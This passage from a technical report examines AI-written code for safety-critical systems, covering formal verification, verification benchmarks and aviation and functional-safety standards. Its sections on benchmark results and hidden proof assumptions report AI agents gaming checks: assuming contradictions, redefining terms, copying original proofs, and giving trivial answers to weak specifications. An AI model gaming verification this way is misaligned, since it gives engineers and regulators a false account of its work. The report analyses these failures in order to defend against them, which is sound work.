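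Suppose the code computes the margin d = m − r and returns it. On entry, register R0 holds *r* and R1 holds *m*. The allocator's version subtracts R0 from R1, stores the result in R0 and returns. The validator works backwards:

1. At the return, R0 must hold *d*.
2. Before the subtraction, R1 must therefore hold *m* and R0 must hold *r*.
3. On entry, the registers hold exactly these values, so the validator accepts.

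If the allocator had assigned both variables to R0, step 2 would require R0 to hold *m* and *r* at once. Nothing guarantees that, so the validator would reject the code and the compilation would fail. The validator never examines how the allocator chose the registers, so even a language model could do the allocation without invalidating the proof.

The validator can be this strict because it compares two precisely defined programs. An AI code generator usually starts from a requirement in English, which somebody has to turn into a specification before a checker can use it.

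### The precedent in certification

Aviation projects already pair an unqualified generator with a qualified checker. MathWorks' Embedded Coder generates C code from Simulink diagrams. Simulink Code Inspector, also from MathWorks, compares the code with the diagram and reports any unmatched parts of either. A project can leave Embedded Coder unqualified and qualify Code Inspector to get credit for source code reviews.

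In the TQL table, a generator whose output is not verified needs TQL-1 for level A software, with 76 objectives. A tool that can fail only by missing an error needs TQL-5, with 14 objectives, or TQL-4 if the project also drops other work because of its result. The requirements for the checker are lower because a fault gets past it only if the generator makes a mistake and the checker misses it. If 6% of 5,000 functions are faulty and the checker misses one faulty function in 1,000, about 0.3 faulty functions would get through on average.

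A fixed checker also suits TQL-5 better than an AI reviewer because its developers can state exactly which functions it must reject. Testers can choose cases for each rule, and a list of known problems can include the conditions that trigger each one.

The savings are smaller outside aviation. In a car project, a strong checker can support a TCL1 rating for the generator, but the checker is rated TCL3 if no later step would catch its errors. The team then has to qualify the checker, which is feasible because validation can cover its rules one by one. The current edition of IEC 61508 keeps the generator in class T3 regardless of the checker.

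Qt's *AI Productivity without Certification Risk* advertises a limited version of this arrangement. Before integration, code from an AI assistant must pass Qt's AI-free analyser under the same rules as any other code. The company also claims that AI tools that help developers understand the analyser's findings fall outside tool qualification, which is reasonable for explanations. However, the analyser checks whether code follows coding and architecture rules, not whether a function does its job.

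### How well can AI write code that a checker accepts?

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof, a task they call vericoding. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and each model usually had five attempts, seeing the checker's error messages after each failure. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9% respectively, which is a fairer guide to what a team using one model could have expected.

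Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, whereas Verus requires the model to handle overflow in machine integers. This difference matters for embedded software. If a processor stores torque in tenths of a newton-metre as 16-bit signed numbers, adding 2,000 Nm to 2,000 Nm should give 40,000 tenths, but the sum wraps round to −25,536. Some of Dafny's advantage may therefore come from ignoring a problem that brake code has to handle. Bursuc and colleagues also point out that Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have had fewer examples to learn from.

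Models do better when the code already exists and they only have to prove it correct. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) got an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to prove 86% of a standard set of Dafny programs by adding proof hints, removing unnecessary loop statements and blocking any change to the program itself. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model reached 70%, so a company that wants a pinned local model has a workable option.

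*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of 849 tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each task took about 15 minutes and cost $13.65 on average. Removing the human experts' helper lemmas from 460 tasks lowered the success rate on those tasks from 92% to 87%. On the hardest project, a controller for server clusters, the success rate without the lemmas was 41%, at $96 per task. If a safety-critical project had 5,000 functions of similar average difficulty, a 94% success rate would still leave 300 for engineers to prove.

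*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on 60 proof targets from six Verus projects. The researchers removed the original proof in stages, from a single lemma up to the whole supporting structure. The model proved 52 of the targets with all the help removed, but reliably solved only 35% of the stages. Long proofs cause most of that gap, because each stage counts equally and one target supplied 894 of the 2,784 stages. The model proved every target with fewer than 50 stages, and all eight it failed had at least 86. The researchers limited each attempt to $5, so a larger budget might have helped.

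In a preliminary trial, the same model downloaded the original project and copied its proofs in 11 attempts. Copying invalidates a benchmark result, but in a real project a copied proof is as good as a new one if the checker accepts it.

Recent results in Lean are also strong. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex with recent models solved 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks from software projects under the benchmark's own rules.

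These tasks leave the agent little choice about the design of the code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on writing and proving whole Lean projects from fixed interfaces and specifications. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, met 87% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of 43 projects within the limit of 90 minutes per project. The remaining specifications tended to need shared facts about the whole project, which the agent had to discover and organise.

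The task is hardest when the model starts from a plain-language description and must write the code, specification and proof itself. In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code for 97.5% of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, a correct specification for 57% and a valid proof for 14%. It got all three right for only 6.8%. These problems involve more intricate algorithms than most control functions, so the proof score may underestimate how well the model would do on a torque limiter.

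| Source | Given to the model | The model writes | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Specification of a short program | Code and proof | One model: 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Dafny code and specification | Proof hints | 86% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rust code, specification and lemma statements | Proof | 94% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same without lemmas, for 460 tasks | Proof | 87% |
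| Silva and colleagues | Rust code and specification without lemmas | Proof | 52 of 60 targets |
| Lwin | Statement to prove and the surrounding Lean project | Proof | 100 of 100 tasks |
| Ye and colleagues | Interfaces and specifications for a project | Code and proofs | 27 of 43 projects |
| Xie and colleagues | Plain-language problem | Specification, code and proof | 6.8% |

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the tasks, budgets and languages differ. They suggest that AI helps a team most when engineers write the specification, and least when the model has to work out what the code is for.

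### A correct proof of the wrong property

Suppose a team specifies only that the brake function must never return more than the maximum torque. A function that always returns zero satisfies this. The checker accepts a valid proof that the function meets the specification, even though the car would not brake.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of accepted Dafny solutions and found that models gave trivial answers where the specification was weak. Across the study's three languages, about 9% of the accepted solutions they inspected had specifications that were too weak.

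In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that an accepted proof can mean very little. They reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no required result, so Dafny had checked only matters such as whether the code would finish running. The pipeline's sample prompt also stated no required result, and the model was following that example.

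Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 on another. Weak specifications, faulty tests, or errors in the translation into Rust could explain these failures, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Engineers can review the specification for gaps, but they miss some. The specification can be shorter than the code, and engineers can compare it with the requirement without following any algorithm. Even so, automatic tests found 60 of Xie and colleagues' specifications that accepted wrong answers after human experts had reviewed them. Specifications for real systems can also be long. They averaged 498 lines in the tasks that Yang and colleagues collected, because proving one function can depend on definitions from the whole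 system.

Xie and colleagues translate a specification into a program, then test whether the program rejects wrong answers. The table applies this test to the brake function, with a request of 300 Nm and a limit of 250 Nm.

| Specification | Result 250 (correct) | Result 300 | Result 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t ≤ m | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| t ≤ m and t ≤ r | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| t ≤ m and t ≤ r and (t = r or t = m) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

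The wrong answers have to come from the requirement, because a model that misunderstood it would also choose the wrong examples. None of the three specifications covers an invalid signal, and testing won't reveal this omission unless somebody thinks of the case. Reviewers still need to start from the hazards and ask what is missing.

Specifications can also contradict one another. The function can't always return at least 50 Nm and never exceed the limit if the limit is 40 Nm. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that no program can meet a set of specifications, and used these proofs to correct errors that their own reviewers had missed. A project could also accept such proofs and send them to the engineers who wrote the requirements.

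AI can draft specifications, but engineers should check and correct them. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that models write single assertions more reliably than full contracts. It also cites an earlier language-processing tool that correctly formalised 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch, leaving about 64 for engineers to find and repair.

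### Assumptions hidden in the proof

A proof establishes its conclusion only if its assumptions are true. Most proof tools let a user assume a statement without proving it, which is useful while work is in progress. An agent can misuse this by assuming something contradictory, such as 0 = 1, from which any claim follows. The checker can then accept the claim that the limiter returns the lower torque even if it doesn't.

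Teams can ban new assumptions automatically. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with a setting that disallows them. Silva and colleagues used a separate program that rejected new assumptions and any change to the executable code or specification. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, 14% of the best agent's failures to prove a specification occurred because the grader rejected the submission as cheating. Some of those would have counted as successes without a ban on new assumptions.

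Assumptions can also come from code that the agent didn't write. The Claude Code and Codex agents that Lwin tested without his framework solved 93 to 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules but 82 to 89 when he allowed only three standard axioms. The projects contained lemmas that depended on unproved statements, so proofs that used those lemmas depended on those statements too.

An agent could also change what a specification means without editing its text. In Lwin's example, a Lean term means the greatest element of a set. If the agent redefines it to mean any element, the statement to prove looks the same but no longer requires the element to be the greatest. His framework therefore rejects new definitions that change the meaning of names in the target. *AxDafny* (2026) takes a related approach in Dafny. According to Vempaty and colleagues, it rejects missing or trivially true postconditions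 and ways of bypassing the proof.

A safety-critical project can't avoid all assumptions. The proof of the brake function has to assume something about its inputs, for example that the torque limit isn't negative. The team can keep a list of approved assumptions and have the checker reject any others. Somebody must also confirm that each approved assumption holds, because unverified code elsewhere in the car may call the function with a negative limit.

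### Faults in the checker

A checker's faults are more dangerous when an AI agent writes the proofs, because the agent may make many faulty submissions before a correct one. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in 100,000 faulty submissions. If engineers send it 100 faulty functions in a project, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 0.1%. If an agent makes 20 faulty attempts at each of 5,000 functions, it sends 100,000, and the chance rises to about 63%. An agent that learns from each rejection may find a fault in the checker sooner than this calculation suggests.

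A second, separately written checker reduces that risk. The largest proofs in Lwin's work had to pass both Lean's kernel and an independent one called nanoda. In one configuration on the 100 software tasks, the independent checker accepted 63 of the 69 proofs it checked, and in another it accepted all 69. The team would have to investigate any proof on which the two checkers disagree. Two checkers can still share a fault, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, and using both won't help if the specification is wrong.

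The agent must not be able to change the checker or its settings. Ye and colleagues copy only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh project before grading it. Lwin's framework records a digest, a fingerprint of the files, to confirm that the stored proof is the one that passed.

CompCert's developers proved its validator correct. Most verification languages have no such proof for their whole toolchain, so their users rely on testing, the record of known problems and the solver's reputation, much as compiler users do.

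### What happens after the proof

A proof about source code doesn't show that the processor will run it correctly or in time. The proved limiter may still respond too late if the operating system delays it, or it may use a torque limit that is a second old.

Asking for a proof can even make timing worse. Ye and colleagues found five runs in which agents had replaced an efficient algorithm that was hard to prove correct with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. All the proofs were valid. In a brake controller, such a change could make the function miss its deadline, and checking the code against the specification wouldn't reveal this unless the specification included the deadline.

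The compiler is another gap. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) tested compilers with randomly generated programs. After about six years of processor time, it had found no wrong code from the verified middle part of CompCert, but it did find faults elsewhere in that compiler. In one, CompCert generated an instruction with an offset too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal model of the processor had left out that limit.

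Pipelines that prove a program correct in one language and run it in another need a translator, which may be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues lost 209 accepted Dafny programs on one benchmark because the translation to Python failed. Those failures were visible, but a translator could also change a calculation without any error message.

Aviation projects already test software on the target computer, and they still need to when they have a proof. A proof can replace some source code review and possibly some tests of single functions, but the team has to measure execution time, test with real sensors and check how the parts work together.

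Some requirements can't go into a specification. Engineers can specify that braking torque changes by no more than 50 Nm in 10 milliseconds, but not that braking feels predictable to a nervous driver. No formula defines every image that contains a pedestrian. For such requirements, the team needs trials with people or with representative data. A proof can cover only the surrounding code, for example by showing that it slows the car when the camera fails.

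### Which software could this route cover now?

The strongest candidates are short functions on whole numbers with exact requirements, and general properties that apply to any program, such as never dividing by zero or reading outside an array. The verifier supplies the specification for these general properties, so the engineers can't write it too weakly. But proving them doesn't show that the function does its job.

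| Kind of software | Can AI-written proofs cover it now? | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from overflow, division by zero and illegal memory access | Yes, in languages with suitable tools | Whether the function does its job |
| Limiters, range checks and votes between sensors | Yes, with a reviewed specification | Timing, sensor faults and compilation |
| Programs that read and write messages | Often: GPT-6 Sol proved all ten sampled targets in a Rust library for this | Whether both ends use the same message format |
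| State machines and interlocks | For rules such as "the door stays locked under pressure" | Deadlines, and rules that nobody wrote down |
| Storage and operating-system code | In part: GPT-6 Sol proved all ten targets in a storage log but five of ten in a memory-management project | Hardware behaviour and tasks that run at once |
| Control laws that use floating-point numbers | Not as a routine method | Rounding, stability and response of the vehicle |
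| Camera perception and warning displays | No, apart from the surrounding logic | Trials with representative data and users |

The "yes" rows are a judgement based on small programs and open-source systems, because none of these experiments produced software for certification. Control laws rank low partly because evidence is lacking. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need floating-point arithmetic because Verus didn't support it for their purposes. Ye and colleagues say their collection lacks concurrent and time-dependent protocols, which are common in vehicles and aircraft.

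Programming language is a practical obstacle too. Dafny and Lean aren't normal choices for production controllers, and much existing automotive code is in C or C++. A supplier could start by writing new, self-contained functions in SPARK or Rust and calling them from the existing program. For each function, engineers would have to check that the calling code meets the assumptions in the proof, because the verifier doesn't examine that code.

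## What have aviation and space authorities said?

Aviation authorities have published hundreds of pages about AI, nearly all of them about AI that works inside an aircraft or an air traffic system. If an onboard neural network finds the runway in a camera image, the authority has to judge how the network behaves. But when an AI code generator writes the elevator limiter, the aircraft carries only the limiter, which is ordinary code that engineers can read, test and trace to a requirement. Guidance on the runway detector therefore doesn't establish how far a team may rely on the code generator.

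### EASA's filter for AI-based tools

The clearest statement on AI tools comes from the European regulator. EASA (2026) submitted a discussion paper to a conference of the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, held in Kuala Lumpur from 7 to 11 September. One paragraph covers AI-based tools that approved organisations use, such as manufacturers and maintenance companies. EASA's position there is as follows:

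- The assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI.
- Each area of aviation should apply its own risk-based filter to decide whether a tool needs qualification.
- A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.
- If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

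The last two points repeat the logic of DO-178C and support the argument that a team can verify everything the AI writes instead of qualifying the generator. EASA mentions neither DO-330 nor code generators, so the filter would also apply beyond airborne software, for example to an airline's tool for sorting safety reports. No equivalent of DO-330 explains how to qualify such a tool.

A team whose engineers read only the most important tests hasn't "fully and independently" verified the model's output. EASA doesn't address whether a second AI model could do the independent verification. A team shouldn't assume that it could, because programs from different AI agents often fail on the same inputs.

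EASA's wording also does not specify how demanding qualification would be. Under DO-330, an AI reviewer whose clean reports nobody checks may need only TQL-5, even for level A software. "Commensurate with the associated risk" could mean using those same qualification levels, or requiring more evidence for a reviewer of level A software than for a reviewer of level C software. EASA does not describe what evidence would qualify a language model at any level.

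EASA also warns in the paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that operators may trust a system too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic, how they detect degraded performance after deployment, and what documentation and audit access the authority needs. EASA drafted these questions for AI in operation, but they suit coding tools too. A team whose reviewers approve 6,000 lines an hour would struggle to show that the human role is realistic, and a team that reaches its model through a vendor's service would struggle with the questions about degraded performance and audit access.

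The paper has no legal force, and an applicant can't cite it as a means of compliance, but it is good evidence of how EASA staff would approach the question. EASA offers it as a contribution to international exchange and doesn't suggest that other authorities copy one regulatory model unchanged.

### What EASA plans to regulate

Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, next to rulemaking and further exploration of the technology, but give no detail. Three months earlier, EASA (2025) had scheduled a workshop on trustworthy tools as part of its AI rulemaking task, RMT.0742, so it's unclear whether rules on tools will come from that task or separately. At the same event, EASA held a panel on operational tools within approved organisations, with speakers from Swiss International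 Airlines and Airbus Protect. EASA may therefore have the daily work of airlines and maintenance firms in mind at least as much as software development.

EASA's AI rulemaking has produced one proposal so far, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It contains draft specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on an earlier concept paper about machine learning in aviation systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal prepares the industry for AI that assists people or teams up with them. A tool that writes code for engineers to verify does not clearly fit that description.

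In September 2026, the proposal was still some way from becoming a rule. AVweb reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA's responses were pending. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The "domain-specific" filter in the conference paper would fit naturally there, but EASA hasn't said that it will include it.

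EASA also publishes concept papers to show applicants what it is likely to expect once rules exist. In Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but that it may refer to it in certification projects. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's announcement doesn't mention development tools, but Charrier points to the draft in his June 2026 slides on AI-based tooling.

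The concept papers grade AI by how much a human takes part during operation, from assistance at Level 1 to advanced automation at Level 3. That scale would be a poor guide to which coding tools need qualification. Under EASA's filter, an agent that works alone all night may need no qualification if engineers fully verify its code the next day, but an assistant that suggests one line at a time would need it if nobody verified the lines.

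### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA does not appear to have published a position on AI-written airborne code. Its closest document is the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the head of its aviation safety office signed on 23 July 2024. The roadmap sets out plans and principles, not rules. It deals mainly with neural networks inside aircraft, but a few passages are relevant to development tools.

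The FAA acknowledges that its regulations and guidance were written without AI in mind, but concludes that they are general enough to apply anyway. The most important point is that companies are responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". A manufacturer couldn't excuse a reversed comparison in the elevator limiter by blaming the model's vendor. The FAA asks for the same evidence whether a person or a model wrote the code, which fits the no-credit argument.

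The FAA wants the industry to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because talking about AI as a person blurs who is responsible. It is mainly concerned about pilots who expect a system to reason like a colleague, but the same principle counts against treating an AI code generator as a junior engineer, to whom the tool qualification rules would not apply.

The FAA is more hopeful about AI that checks software. Its second priority for AI in safety work, after data analysis, is to study language models for software development, testing and requirements traceability. It suggests that such models might do this work with more assurance than people do by hand, because people also make mistakes, but it notes that a model can invent material or fail to meet some criteria. The FAA expected research on AI for safety to demonstrate feasibility in three to six years, between 2027 and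 2030.

One planned use of AI is to generate test plans and test data from clearly defined requirements. Another is to find conditions that cause a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The FAA also imagines a model that reads all the material about an aircraft and identifies gaps in the compliance reports. As with any AI reviewer, engineers could check the gaps it finds, but if it found none, they would learn little about whether any exist.

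In the roadmap, the FAA names DO-330 among the standards that it might extend for AI, without explaining how. It also planned two policy drafts for the end of 2024:

- A policy statement would tell applicants to disclose AI that they plan to use in their systems or "in the development of documents", and to discuss a certification path early. This would probably cover AI-drafted requirements and plans. It is less clear that it would cover source code.
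- A policy memo would list considerations for machine learning "used in the development of airborne systems and equipment". That could mean coding tools, or it could mean models that become part of the equipment.

Neither appears to have been published. The disclosure requirement would matter because an authority can't ask how a team verified a tool's output if it doesn't know the team used the tool.

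### US policies that cover only government staff

Some US documents have a narrower scope than their titles suggest. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2024) took effect on 3 October 2024, was due to be cancelled a year later, and applied to the agency's own employees and contractors. *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy for Agency Personnel* (Gilbert, 2025) describes an interim notice with the same audience. A follow-up notice, the FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services*, forbids agency staff to cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. An FAA engineer therefore can't cite a chatbot's output as grounds for accepting a manufacturer's test results, but the notice doesn't cover the manufacturer's own use of AI.

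The new AI policy of the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, explicitly excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. The policy is dated 26 August 2026, but its closing line gives the effective date as "JULY XX, 2026". A supplier would be unwise to copy its rules. For example, the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff have saved them elsewhere as official records. A team that did this with its coding agent would soon be unable to tell which functions a faulty model version had written.

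### The machine-learning standard from SAE and EUROCAE

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing the industry's main standard on AI in aviation, ARP6983 / ED-324. Their joint committee, set up in 2019, combines SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114. The committee's slides for an August 2025 FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the draft as covering aeronautical systems "implemented with machine learning". The slides don't mention tools that write or check code, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page likewise describes the group's subject as aeronautical systems that implement AI.

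The committee began from the problem that engineers can't trace the inside of a neural network to functional requirements. When a neural network is part of the flight software, the product itself therefore lacks full traceability. AI-written code doesn't have this problem.

The standard would also be hard to extend to code generators. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, in software up to level C. The committee has postponed reinforcement learning, which developers of language models commonly use, to a second issue. The elevator limiter is level A, so the standard would exclude it even if its scope included tools.

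The publication date has also slipped several times. EUROCAE's page gives a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and aimed for June 2026. In June 2026, Charrier gave the end of 2026 as the date. The standard does not appear to have come out by early October. After publication, it will be voluntary guidance until an authority recognises it as a way to show compliance, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C.

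### Military and space authorities

On 10 October 2025, the UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a notice that is effective immediately but purely informative. The MAA treats AI as conceptually the same as any other approach to development, because the developer has to assure the output to the required level. The notice covers AI inside air systems, though the MAA adds that its principles may help elsewhere. If AI replaces software or a human decision, the MAA suggests that developers may aim for performance at least equivalent to what it replaces. DO-178C sets the same standard for a qualified tool. The MAA also cautions that testing can't cover every foreseeable condition and is no substitute for development assurance, so a team couldn't use a large set of passing tests to excuse a poorly controlled process.

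NASA contributes to the roadmap by researching the Overarching Properties with the FAA. These are a way to argue that a system is safe without following a fixed list of objectives. A developer has to establish three properties. For the elevator limiter, *intent* means that the stated behaviour is what the aircraft needs, *correctness* means that the code does what the statement requires, and *innocuity* means that anything extra in the code does no unacceptable harm. The FAA finds innocuity the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can list everything the network might do. It should be easier to show for AI-written code, since a reviewer can find an unrequested diagnostic mode by tracing each line to a requirement. The FAA regards the approach as promising where traditional methods don't fit, but it is still research.

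Neither NASA nor the European space bodies appear to have published a rule for AI-written flight software, so a space team has to justify its use of an AI tool under the software standards it already applies. For European projects, these are generally the standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Marking every requirement, function and test that a model produced would help, because the team otherwise can't show that someone independent verified all of them.

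### What an applicant can rely on today

| Document | Date | Legal weight | AI that writes or checks code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | 2011 | The FAA and EASA accept them as one means of compliance | Covered, like any other tool |
| FAA roadmap | July 2024 | Plan | Company responsibility and research plans |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Not definitive, but EASA may refer to it in projects | Not its subject |
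| Military Aviation Authority notice | October 2025 | Informative | Not its subject |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal | Not its stated subject |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft for comment | Absent from EASA's announcement |
| EASA conference paper | September 2026 | Discussion paper, no legal force | Covered, as part of AI-based tools in general |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | In draft | None yet | Absent from the 2025 slides |

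For civil aircraft, an applicant can therefore rely only on the first row. A team that wants credit for an AI reviewer has to negotiate criteria with the authority. For a novel project, the FAA records these in an *issue paper* and EASA in a *certification review item*. The FAA advises companies to approach it early and to start with less critical functions. Starting there suits an AI reviewer because, under DO-330, the tool needs TQL-5 at both level D and level A if the project drops no other work. The team would have to produce the same kind of evidence for the tool at either level, but a missed fault would do much less harm at level D.

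## What have other safety standards and the tool industry said?

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), is the broadest document on the question outside aviation. It covers AI that runs inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. The last category includes AI code generators. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

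TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers advice and sets no requirements, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a page from the testing and certification company Nemko Digital. ISO and IEC acknowledge in the report that established functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it.

### How TR 5469 grades an AI coding tool

The technical report grades AI on two scales. One of them, the *usage level*, depends on where engineers use the AI and what it can affect. The definitions below come from the report, and the examples apply them to a car.

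| Usage level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI in a safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | A neural network sets the braking force |
| A2 | AI in a safety-related system, where it can't make automatic decisions | A neural network reports signs of brake wear |
| B1 | AI used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A language model writes the brake torque limiter |
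| B2 | AI used only in development, for a function that can't make automatic decisions | A language model writes code that records brake faults for a mechanic |
| C | AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly | A neural network keeps a longer distance, so the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | AI that can't affect the safety function because it is isolated from it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

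On the plainest reading, the difference between B1 and B2 depends on the finished function, not on how much the team trusts the tool. The torque limiter acts without human approval, so a model that writes its code is at B1 whether it works unattended or suggests one line at a time, and whether or not an engineer reads the code.

The *technology class* depends on whether engineers can show that the AI is safe enough. In Class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can cover the rest with additional methods. In Class III, no known methods can cover the rest. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III.

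A grid combines the two scales, and its entries are the same for every level from A1 to C. Class I technology follows existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and no suitable requirements for Class III were known at the time of publication. Using a model only during development therefore doesn't by itself relax the requirements.

It is more sensible to read the grid as letting independent verification move a Class III code generator into Class II, because ISO and IEC name additional verification and validation among the methods that can supply missing evidence. Read literally, the grid offers no route for a Class III generator even if engineers verify every line. Reviews, tests and a proof could supply the missing evidence for the torque limiter, but they might not for a function with no exact specification.

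DO-178C reaches the same result more directly, because its test is whether anyone verifies the tool's output. TR 5469 instead grades the AI by properties such as whether engineers can specify and interpret its behaviour. Its two worked examples are a car's camera system and the protective stop of a warehouse robot, both at level A1 and in Class II, and neither shows how to apply these properties to a tool.

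A note to the grid also limits every level except D to models that learn only during development. A coding assistant that kept learning from a project's files while engineers used it would fall outside the grid.

### What Annex A adds

Annex A goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the industrial standard, and comments on how each applies to AI. It is written for people who build AI systems and covers only the Class I parts of those systems. One entry calls automatic software generation appropriate for AI elements. That permits engineers to automatically generate software for an AI system, but it doesn't approve using an AI code generator to write software for a brake controller.

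The annex separates parts that stay the same in every application, such as the libraries, from parts that depend on the application, such as the trained model. Coding standards and language subsets suit the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the model. Certified tools are also hard to find, because AI developers typically use commercial off-the-shelf software. The annex gives the example of TensorFlow, which engineers use to train models, as opposed to TensorRT, a certified tool that converts a trained model into a program that runs it. Certifying that program would do little for a brake project, because it could run the model correctly and the model could still write a reversed comparison.

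Some of the annex's advice applies to coding tools by analogy. For probabilistic testing, it calls for a target probability, a defined test set and a systematic specification of what the set should contain. A team that validates a generator on 30,000 functions would need all of these, including an argument that the functions resemble the project's own.

For modifications, the annex recommends a model change protocol that defines in advance which events can change the model and what engineers must then do. A team that uses a hosted model could write such a protocol for new versions that its vendor announces, but it wouldn't help with unannounced changes.

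The annex also allows a second AI model to monitor the first, but advises engineers to consider whether the two differ in training data as well as in algorithm. The same advice would apply to a model that reviews code written by another model. Vendors seldom disclose enough about their training data for a team to follow this advice.

Ladkin published a critique of the technical report in a safety journal, and *No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025) also found it inadequate.

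### The planned successor

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. They first planned a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but deleted that project on 6 May 2024 and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* the same day. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

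The new specification has a wider scope than TR 5469, which covers AI used to design and develop safety functions. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists AI used to "design, develop and verify" them, so AI reviewers, test generators and warning filters would be covered too. Engineers would apply the specification alongside the functional safety standard for their field.

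Charrier's June 2026 slides mention an Appendix C in the draft, titled "AI Tool Classification and Qualification", but don't give its criteria. To be useful, the appendix would have to settle whether independent verification lowers a tool's class and whether a second model can do the verifying. It would also have to specify what evidence can qualify a language model and how much of that evidence a team must produce again when the model changes.

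Much of the work on TS 22440 concerns AI inside products. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of ISO/IEC's AI committee and IEC's functional safety committee is writing it for people who integrate AI into safety functions. Ladkin wrote in July 2025 that nobody he knew on the team revising IEC 61508 saw how a deep neural network could meet the software part of that standard. Many of those people were working on TS 22440 to specify how engineers could use encapsulated networks of this kind. He considered TS 22440 much more detailed than TR 5469 and an attempt to be more rigorous.

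In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) described the group's direction before a meeting in Sydney that October. He is head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors and would be affected by the result. He wanted the AI community to adopt requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that a concept works, instead of celebrating when a system "showed nice behaviour".

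He also expected the burden of justification to shift. At present an engineer would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk of using AI, but one day they might have to explain why they didn't use it. He was writing about AI in safety equipment, but the same could happen with reviews if AI tools reliably find faults that people miss.

### Cars

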